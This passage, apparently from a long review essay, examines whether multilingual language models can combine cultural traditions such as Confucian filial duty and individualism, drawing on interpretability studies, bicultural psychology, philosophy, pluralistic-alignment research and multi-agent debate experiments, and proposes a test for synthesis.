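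Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences and four newer models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent of a word appeared in the earlier layers for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, the model trained on the most languages. It appeared most often for nouns and verbs. Steering towards a topic worked better with vectors made from English text than from text in the language of the answer, so the English-like states affect the output.

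A model can develop a middle stage shared across languages without training on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, and another model on four languages without English. In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers used many of the same features for every language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes the shared space as organised around whichever language dominates the training data, usually English.

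The measuring tool also affects how English a model's internal states seem. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several tools to the same states. The logit lens found much more English than a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. The two methods often disagreed about the main language, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. The paper also found that instruction tuning hardly made the states more English. But in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study, post-training greatly changed which countries models named, so a model's default country can probably change without much change in its internal language.

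An English-like state also doesn't commit a model to Anglophone values. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether a model's internal language brings cultural bias, but the language measurements above can't show whether it does. English text also includes Indian newspapers and Nigerian novels, and a model could represent the English word "duty" internally before advising a Hindi speaker to go home to their ageing parents. To test the connection, researchers could ask a model in Hindi for advice about ageing parents, steer its middle layers towards or away from English, and have Hindi speakers compare the answers. If the advice stayed equally individualist and its quality didn't drop, the English-like states would be an unlikely cause of the default.

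## Whether models can combine traditions, and how that could be tested

Even a model that used everything it knew about filial duty and personal freedom would need a way to handle conflicts between them. A synthesis handles these conflicts with reasons from both traditions. Researchers can't identify a synthesis by its vocabulary, because a model can mention both duty and freedom without either affecting its advice.

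### Four criteria

If a model combines traditions, reasons from each should affect its recommendation. A researcher can check this by changing the facts of the case. In the ageing-parents dilemma, a sister could live next door to the parents, or nobody else could be able to help. The child could have spent ten years building the career abroad, or the job could be temporary and one the child dislikes. If the advice never changes with the parents' situation, then duty didn't affect it, even if the model mentioned duty, and the same reasoning applies to the child's own plans if the advice never changes with the job.

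A test should examine how a model reaches its recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow the policies of different organisations. It found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. Similarly, two models could both tell the child to go home for a month, one because the father's needs are still unclear and the other because a month is a convenient compromise.

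**Adherents recognise their own view.** Raters from each tradition should find their reasons in the answer, stated roughly as they would state them, even if they disagree with the conclusion. The researcher should report the lower of the two groups' scores, because an average hides one-sided answers. Suppose 90 per cent of individualists and 10 per cent of Confucians recognise their view in one answer, and 55 per cent of each group do in another. The averages are 50 and 55, but the lower scores are 10 and 55. People within a tradition also disagree, so the researcher needs a baseline, such as how many Confucian raters recognise their view in a letter by another Confucian.

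To test whether the answer is more than a midpoint, the researcher can change what the parents ask for while keeping their needs the same. An averaging model might suggest six months of every year if the parents want the child home for good, and one year if they want two. The father falls just as often either way, so advice based on his needs should change less. It may still change somewhat, because two years away would harm a career less than a permanent move.

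Some dilemmas have no obvious midpoint, which makes averaging easier to spot. For example, a family may want to keep a terminal diagnosis from a grandfather, while his doctor believes he has a right to know. Telling him half the truth would satisfy neither side. The doctor could instead ask him how much he wants to know and whether he would like his children to handle the decisions, which gives weight to both the family's role and his own wishes.

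**The answer holds under irrelevant changes.** The advice and its main reasons should stay the same whether the prompt describes the job or the parents first, and when the researcher translates it. Language is often a legitimate cue, so every version of the prompt has to name both traditions so that switching from English to Hindi adds no information about the family. The researcher also has to repeat each prompt unchanged to measure how much the advice varies without any change. If the model gives the same advice in 90 per cent of repeats and 88 per cent of translations, translation has made almost no difference.

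The table applies three of the criteria to the sample answers from the first section. A single answer can't show whether the advice is stable. The entries on recognition are predictions that raters would have to confirm.

| Sample answer | Reasons that affect the advice | Who would probably recognise their view | More than a midpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is your life" | The child's plans | Individualists | Yes |
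| "Give notice, go home this year" | Duty to parents | Some Confucians | Yes |
| Six months of every year at home | Neither side's | Few on either side | No |
| Both views, then "only you can decide" | None, as it gives no advice | Both in part | No |
| A month at home, then a decision based on the father's needs | Both sides' | Many on both sides | Yes |

An answer should count as a synthesis only if it meets all the criteria, because an entirely one-sided answer passes the midpoint test. A researcher should also ask each question twice, once plainly and once with a request to draw on both traditions. A model that passes only with the request can combine traditions but doesn't do so by default.

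### Bicultural people and switching

Much of the hope that exposure to different traditions leads to combining them comes from research on people who live with two cultures, but the best-known experiments in that field are about switching between cultures. In 1997 Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong pictures of Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, American icons such as Mickey Mouse, or neutral scenes such as clouds. The students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, how far the fish was leading the others rather than being chased by them. The first explanation, which places the cause inside the fish, is more typical of Americans. Ratings averaged 7.22 after the American pictures, 6.74 after the neutral ones and 6.28 after the Chinese ones. In 2000 Hong and colleagues reported a larger effect and set out a general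 account of how cultural symbols activate one of a bicultural person's cultural frames.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, repeated the experiment six times with a total of 2,671 people, and registered their plans in advance. The original gap between the American and Chinese groups was 0.38 standard deviations. Across the six replications, it was 0.035 in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.047. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the original finding probably wasn't a fluke, because other studies had supported it. They suggest that Hong Kong has changed since the 1997 handover, and that young people there now identify less strongly as Chinese.

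That explanation fits badly with another study from the same year. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, found an effect of 1.48 standard deviations among 107 Hong Kong students and 1.06 among 272 mainland students. Mainland adults born before the country's opening in 1978 showed no effect, as expected if switching depends on exposure. But the study was not preregistered, the Hong Kong groups had only about 36 people each, and the Hong Kong effect is almost four times the original one. Participants who saw cultural icons also had to name the country each picture stood for, which may have given away the study's purpose. The preregistered experiments are the stronger evidence, but three of the six used a redrawn fish and they ran mostly online, so the disagreement remains open.

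Even a reliable effect on how a model describes fish would be weak evidence about the advice it gives families. In a meta-analysis of experiments that primed individualism or collectivism, Oyserman and Lee (2008) found moderate effects on thinking style but only small ones on values.

People who don't switch may still have combined their cultures. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Martin and Shao in which people raised in two cultures from early childhood explained events in the same way whichever pictures they saw, while people who met their second culture later did switch. Martin and Shao explain this by arguing that an early mixture produces a single hybrid way of thinking. In *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, West, Zhang and colleagues (2017) likewise treat hybridising, integrating and switching as separate processes, and propose that they can lead to results that neither culture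 would produce alone. Similarly, a model that gives the same advice in Hindi and English may have one culture's view or a mixture of both, and we would have to examine the content of the advice to tell which.

### Multicultural experience and complex thinking

Integrative complexity, a measure from psychology, comes closer to measuring synthesis. It has two parts. Differentiation is accepting that competing views of an issue can each be legitimate, and integration is forming links between them, such as a trade-off or a principle that explains when each applies. Raters score the structure of a person's writing, regardless of which side they take.

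In 2009 Carmit Tadmor, Philip Tetlock and Kaiping Peng studied how this measure relates to life abroad. According to Maddux (2010), they found that living abroad produced more complex thinking only in people who identified with both their home and host cultures, not in those who kept only the old culture or replaced it with the new one. In *Getting the Most Out of Living Abroad*, Tadmor, Galinsky and Maddux (2012) found that people who identified with both cultures had more original ideas on a creativity test, produced more innovations at work and were promoted more often. Integrative complexity statistically accounted for part of the link in all three of their studies.

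It is uncertain which causes which, since people who already think in complex ways may find it easier to identify with two cultures. Studies that follow people over time help somewhat. Tadmor and colleagues cite one in which people living abroad gained more complexity in their thinking over 12 months than a comparison group at home. Maddux, Bivolaru and colleagues, in *Expanding opportunities by opening your mind*, followed students through a ten-month international business course and found that those who engaged more with other cultures gained more complexity and received more job offers. But the students were not assigned to engage more or less, and whatever made some of them curious about their classmates may also have appealed to employers.

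Integrative complexity is also easier to achieve than synthesis. A writer could score well by carefully trading off the child's career against the child's peace of mind, without giving any reason that the parents would accept. Raters from each tradition would notice the omission, but the score would not reflect it.

### Living between cultures and reading about them

If identification with both cultures is what matters, a model's reading may be the wrong kind of experience. Tadmor and Tetlock's *Biculturalism* proposed a model of how contact with a second culture affects thinking. The later papers explain the gain in complexity by accountability. A migrant has to justify the same decision to parents at home and colleagues abroad. They will object to different things, so the migrant learns to anticipate both sets of objections and look for a position that withstands both.

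Pretraining has no equivalent of the migrant's situation. The model has to predict the mother's letter and then the colleague's email, and it can do well on each without ever producing one answer that both would accept. Preference training comes closer because raters judge the model's answers. But developers usually pool the ratings, and under Slocum and colleagues' formula a slim majority can then determine nearly every answer. To imitate the migrant's situation, a developer could have raters from both traditions score the same answer and reward the model according to the lower score.

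Research on people also distinguishes interaction with members of another culture from mere exposure to that culture. *Multicultural Experiences* (Maddux, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, defines such experiences to include both. *A Socio-Cultural Approach to Multicultural Experience* (Aytug, Rua and colleagues, 2018) measured the two separately and found that interaction was associated with more creative thinking, but exposure was not. This finding is correlational and concerns creativity rather than moral judgment. Experiencing foreign films and food is also unlike training on trillions of words, which include many records of people from different cultures arguing with each other. The finding is a reason to doubt that exposure is enough, but it can't show that a model gains nothing from exposure.

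### Whether rival traditions can meet

Philosophers disagree about whether even people can combine traditions. Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions, so there is no neutral standpoint for judging between them. In his view, understanding a rival tradition requires learning its language as a "second first language", as a child would, by taking part in the life of its speakers. Only someone who has done this can tell which parts of one tradition can't be translated into the other. Readers who meet every tradition in a modern international language never encounter those parts, so they tend to think that everything translates.

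MacIntyre allows that traditions can be combined. His main example is Thomas Aquinas, who understood both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy as their adherents did and built a system that dealt with problems in each. A tradition can also reach a crisis that it cannot solve with its own resources. Its adherents may then find, by their own standards rather than neutral ones, that a rival tradition explains the failure better.

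On this view, a model that has read the *Analects* mostly through English commentary about "family obligations" and "work–life balance" has not learned Confucian ethics, even if it does well on a quiz. Based on MacIntyre's argument, researchers could also ask a model which parts of a Confucian argument about parents an individualist would misunderstand, and have bilingual readers who know both traditions check the answer. None of the benchmarks described so far includes such a test.

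Hans-Georg Gadamer gives reading a larger role in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argues that everyone understands a text from within a horizon, the range of what they can see from where they stand, and that this horizon consists partly of prejudgments they have never examined. Readers cannot step out of their horizon, but a text can challenge it, provided they treat the text as possibly right and not just as evidence of what other people once believed. When the challenge succeeds, their horizon widens to include the text's ideas. Gadamer calls this a fusion of horizons, and the resulting view is neither the text's alone nor the one they held before.

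Gadamer's account leaves more room for a system that learns from text, but it requires the reader's own prejudgments to be open to challenge. A model that describes filial duty accurately but still recommends the career every time does not meet this requirement. Varying the parents' situation would reveal this, because the advice would stay the same.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that people with different religions and philosophies can support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons, without settling who is right about the good life. He calls this an overlapping consensus and distinguishes it from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side would abandon if it became stronger. A family could similarly agree on a plan for different reasons. The child might accept a year at home as a freely chosen commitment, while the parents might accept it as the fulfilment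 of a duty. A compromise of six months each way, which neither side thinks is right, would be closer to a truce.

Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about care for one father, and agreement on a plan is weaker than synthesis. The plan may also fail when circumstances change. If the father recovers, the child may think the commitment has ended, while the parents think a duty to them does not end with an illness.

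### Whose standard of success

A synthesis can look fair and still use only one tradition's standard of success. The sample synthesis in the first section has this weakness. It accepts the duty to the parents as binding but treats it as a matter of meeting their needs, so the child may stay abroad and pay a share if others can keep the father safe and the mother company. In the *Analects* (2.7), Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, when they also feed their dogs and horses, and asks what the difference is without reverence. A reader who takes that passage seriously could object that the synthesis turns a relationship into a service that someone else can be paid to provide.

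The opposite bias is also possible. If an answer is worded in terms of choice but the child can keep the job only if the parents approve, the decision is still the parents'.

Well-being is an especially likely hidden standard, because any tradition's demands can be restated as benefits to somebody. Farid and colleagues found that utilitarian reasoning dominated one model's explanations in five of six languages, although their categories may have exaggerated the pattern. Rawls faces a similar complaint because he limits the consensus to "reasonable" doctrines, and critics say a liberal has decided what counts as reasonable.

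Raters who see only the finished answer may miss a hidden standard, particularly if the answer uses their own vocabulary. A researcher could ask people from each tradition to write down beforehand what a good outcome would be a year later. Some might write that the father is safe and the child is content, and others that the child sat with him in the evenings. The researcher would then check which of these outcomes the advice is meant to achieve.

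### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on models has mostly pursued goals other than combining traditions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model, using terms that much of the field has since adopted. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

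Given the ageing-parents dilemma, an Overton model would present the views side by side, and a steerable model would answer from whichever view it was asked to take. A distributional model would tell some users to go home and others to stay, in the same proportions as people do. A single Overton response may "synthesise" the whole set of answers, but only in the sense of gathering them into one text. None of the three definitions requires a model to resolve a conflict between views, so a model could satisfy all of them and never produce a synthesis in the stricter sense.

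Later work has kept to these goals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) restates the three kinds and lists methods for each, such as reward models fitted to a particular user for steering, and opinion surveys for checking distributions. It also notes the view that ordinary training is compatible with the Overton kind, because long answers usually include a few perspectives. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, had a general model use comments from several smaller ones, each representing a community, and needed another model to merge those comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several defensible perspectives by itself. This could help with synthesis, because a model has to produce reasons before it can combine them.

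### Debates between assigned cultures

A debate seems more promising, because participants have to respond to one another. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of one model different personas: Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian. Each persona had an occupation, a life story and priorities such as family harmony or individual achievement. The copies answered a question separately, read one another's answers and revised their own, following the principle of "seeking common ground while reserving differences". A final prompt merged the five revised answers into one.

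Tan and colleagues tested the method on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, about food, festivals, etiquette, habits and customs. Eight models, including GPT-4o, labelled each answer as unbiased or as leaning towards a particular culture. When GPT-4o wrote the English answers, debate with cultural personas raised the average share of unbiased answers from 47.6 to 57.6 per cent. An ordinary debate between copies of the model, without the personas, lowered it to 39.5 per cent.

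The average conceals a remarkable disagreement between the judges.

| Judge | GPT-4o answering directly | After the cultural debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% | +33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% | +13.0 |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0.0 |
| Llama 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% | +1.0 |
| GLM4 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
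| Qwen 32B | 51.0% | 77.0% | +26.0 |

The largest gain came from GPT-4o judging text that GPT-4o had written. Without that judge, the average gain falls from 10 points to about 6.6. Llama labelled nearly every answer biased and GLM4 almost none, so the judges can't have been using the same standard of neutrality. Tan and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a vote between judges with different cultural personas. Measured by that vote, the share of unbiased answers rose from 69 to 86 per cent. However, a tie counts as unbiased when "no bias" is one of the tied labels, which tends to raise every method's score.

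Neutrality is also a different goal from synthesis, and may work against it. In the second round, the copies are instructed to turn culture-specific details into general principles. A claim about what a son owes his father would then become a remark about the importance of family, and the answer would look less biased because it had lost a reason. In one of the paper's examples, answers such as hotpot and roast chicken are replaced by a broader selection including mansaf, a Jordanian dish, and ugali, an East African one. A broader selection is a good answer to a question about food, but the child abroad can't take every option on a list. The negotiated position on parents and children quoted in the first section was similarly unhelpful.

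Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used different models in place of personas. They formed all 21 possible pairs from seven small open models, some trained mainly on English and others on two or more languages. The models in each pair judged whether the behaviour in short stories from 75 countries was acceptable there, exchanged feedback and decided again. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, settled remaining disagreements. The final verdicts were more accurate than those of the single models in 20 of the 21 pairs. For instance, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 scored 63.7 and 68.9 per cent alone, and 79.7 per cent together after a debate.

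The larger model scored 79.2 per cent by itself, roughly the same as when it refereed a debate between two small models. Ki and colleagues point out that in most pairs the small models' own verdicts also improved after the debate, which the referee's involvement can't explain. But every story came with a single country and a short statement of the relevant norm, and only one verdict counted as correct. The task was to apply a stated rule, which is useful for switching between traditions, but it never brought two countries' norms into conflict.

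Plum and colleagues argue that current evaluations don't reveal whether models can reconcile conflicting norms, and that broader datasets can't ensure cultural competence by themselves. Neither debate study tests the second claim, because both changed how finished models interact, not the data they were trained on. Ki and colleagues chose models with different training data, hoping their knowledge would be complementary, and a perfect referee would have gained a lot from combining their verdicts. But the models also differ in developer, design and post-training. None of the work on pluralism or debate described here isolates the effect of training data on a model's ability to combine traditions.

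### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published aims that bear on this question. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act, where feasible, in ways that people from a wide variety of traditions could reasonably accept, to handle conflicts between value systems fairly, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Anthropic also describes the human record of culture, history and philosophy as a better ethical resource than anything the company could write. OpenAI set a more limited aim in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. On moral questions, the assistant should generally present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

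OpenAI's aim resembles Overton pluralism. Anthropic's is closer to synthesis, because handling a conflict fairly may mean resolving it. But an answer that many people could accept might also be vague. Both documents describe what a company wants from its models, and neither includes measurements of how often the models achieve it.

Existing studies of Claude don't fill the gap. Pourdavood found that stating a country hardly changed the substance of Claude Sonnet 4's advice, which counts against switching in that model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the 2026 constitution, so the result doesn't show what that constitution does. The result also doesn't rule out synthesis, since one well-combined answer might suit users in all 12 countries. Pourdavood scored where the advice fell on a survey scale but didn't measure whether people in those countries recognised their own reasons in it.

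### A test for synthesis

A direct test could start with about 40 dilemmas in which two traditions conflict, with both positions described in the prompt. Some should involve traditions that people often discuss together, such as Confucian and liberal ethics, and others should involve rarely discussed pairs. Training data may contain thousands of good answers to the familiar conflicts, so success on the unfamiliar ones would be better evidence of a general ability to combine traditions.

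The test should also include answers written by people, some from only one of the two traditions and others who have lived with both. Raters would not know which answers came from a model. If even the bicultural writers seldom satisfied both groups of raters, a model's failure would reflect the difficulty of the dilemmas more than a weakness in the model. If they often did, their success rate would give developers a realistic target.

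The researchers would have to count the answers that meet all four criteria. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers keep both sides' reasons, 60 per cent satisfy both groups of raters, 45 per cent go beyond a midpoint and 40 per cent are stable. The share that meets every criterion could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent, so the four figures would not show whether the model can combine traditions.

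To find out what training contributes, the researchers could give the same dilemmas to the four model versions proposed in the section on training data, which differ in whether their extra text comes from several traditions and whether it is in several languages. Each version would answer with and without a request to combine the two views. If text from several traditions raised the success rate only when the prompt asked for a combination, the training would have given the model an ability it doesn't use by default. If the text raised the rate only for familiar pairs, the model would probably have learned particular compromises that people had already worked out.
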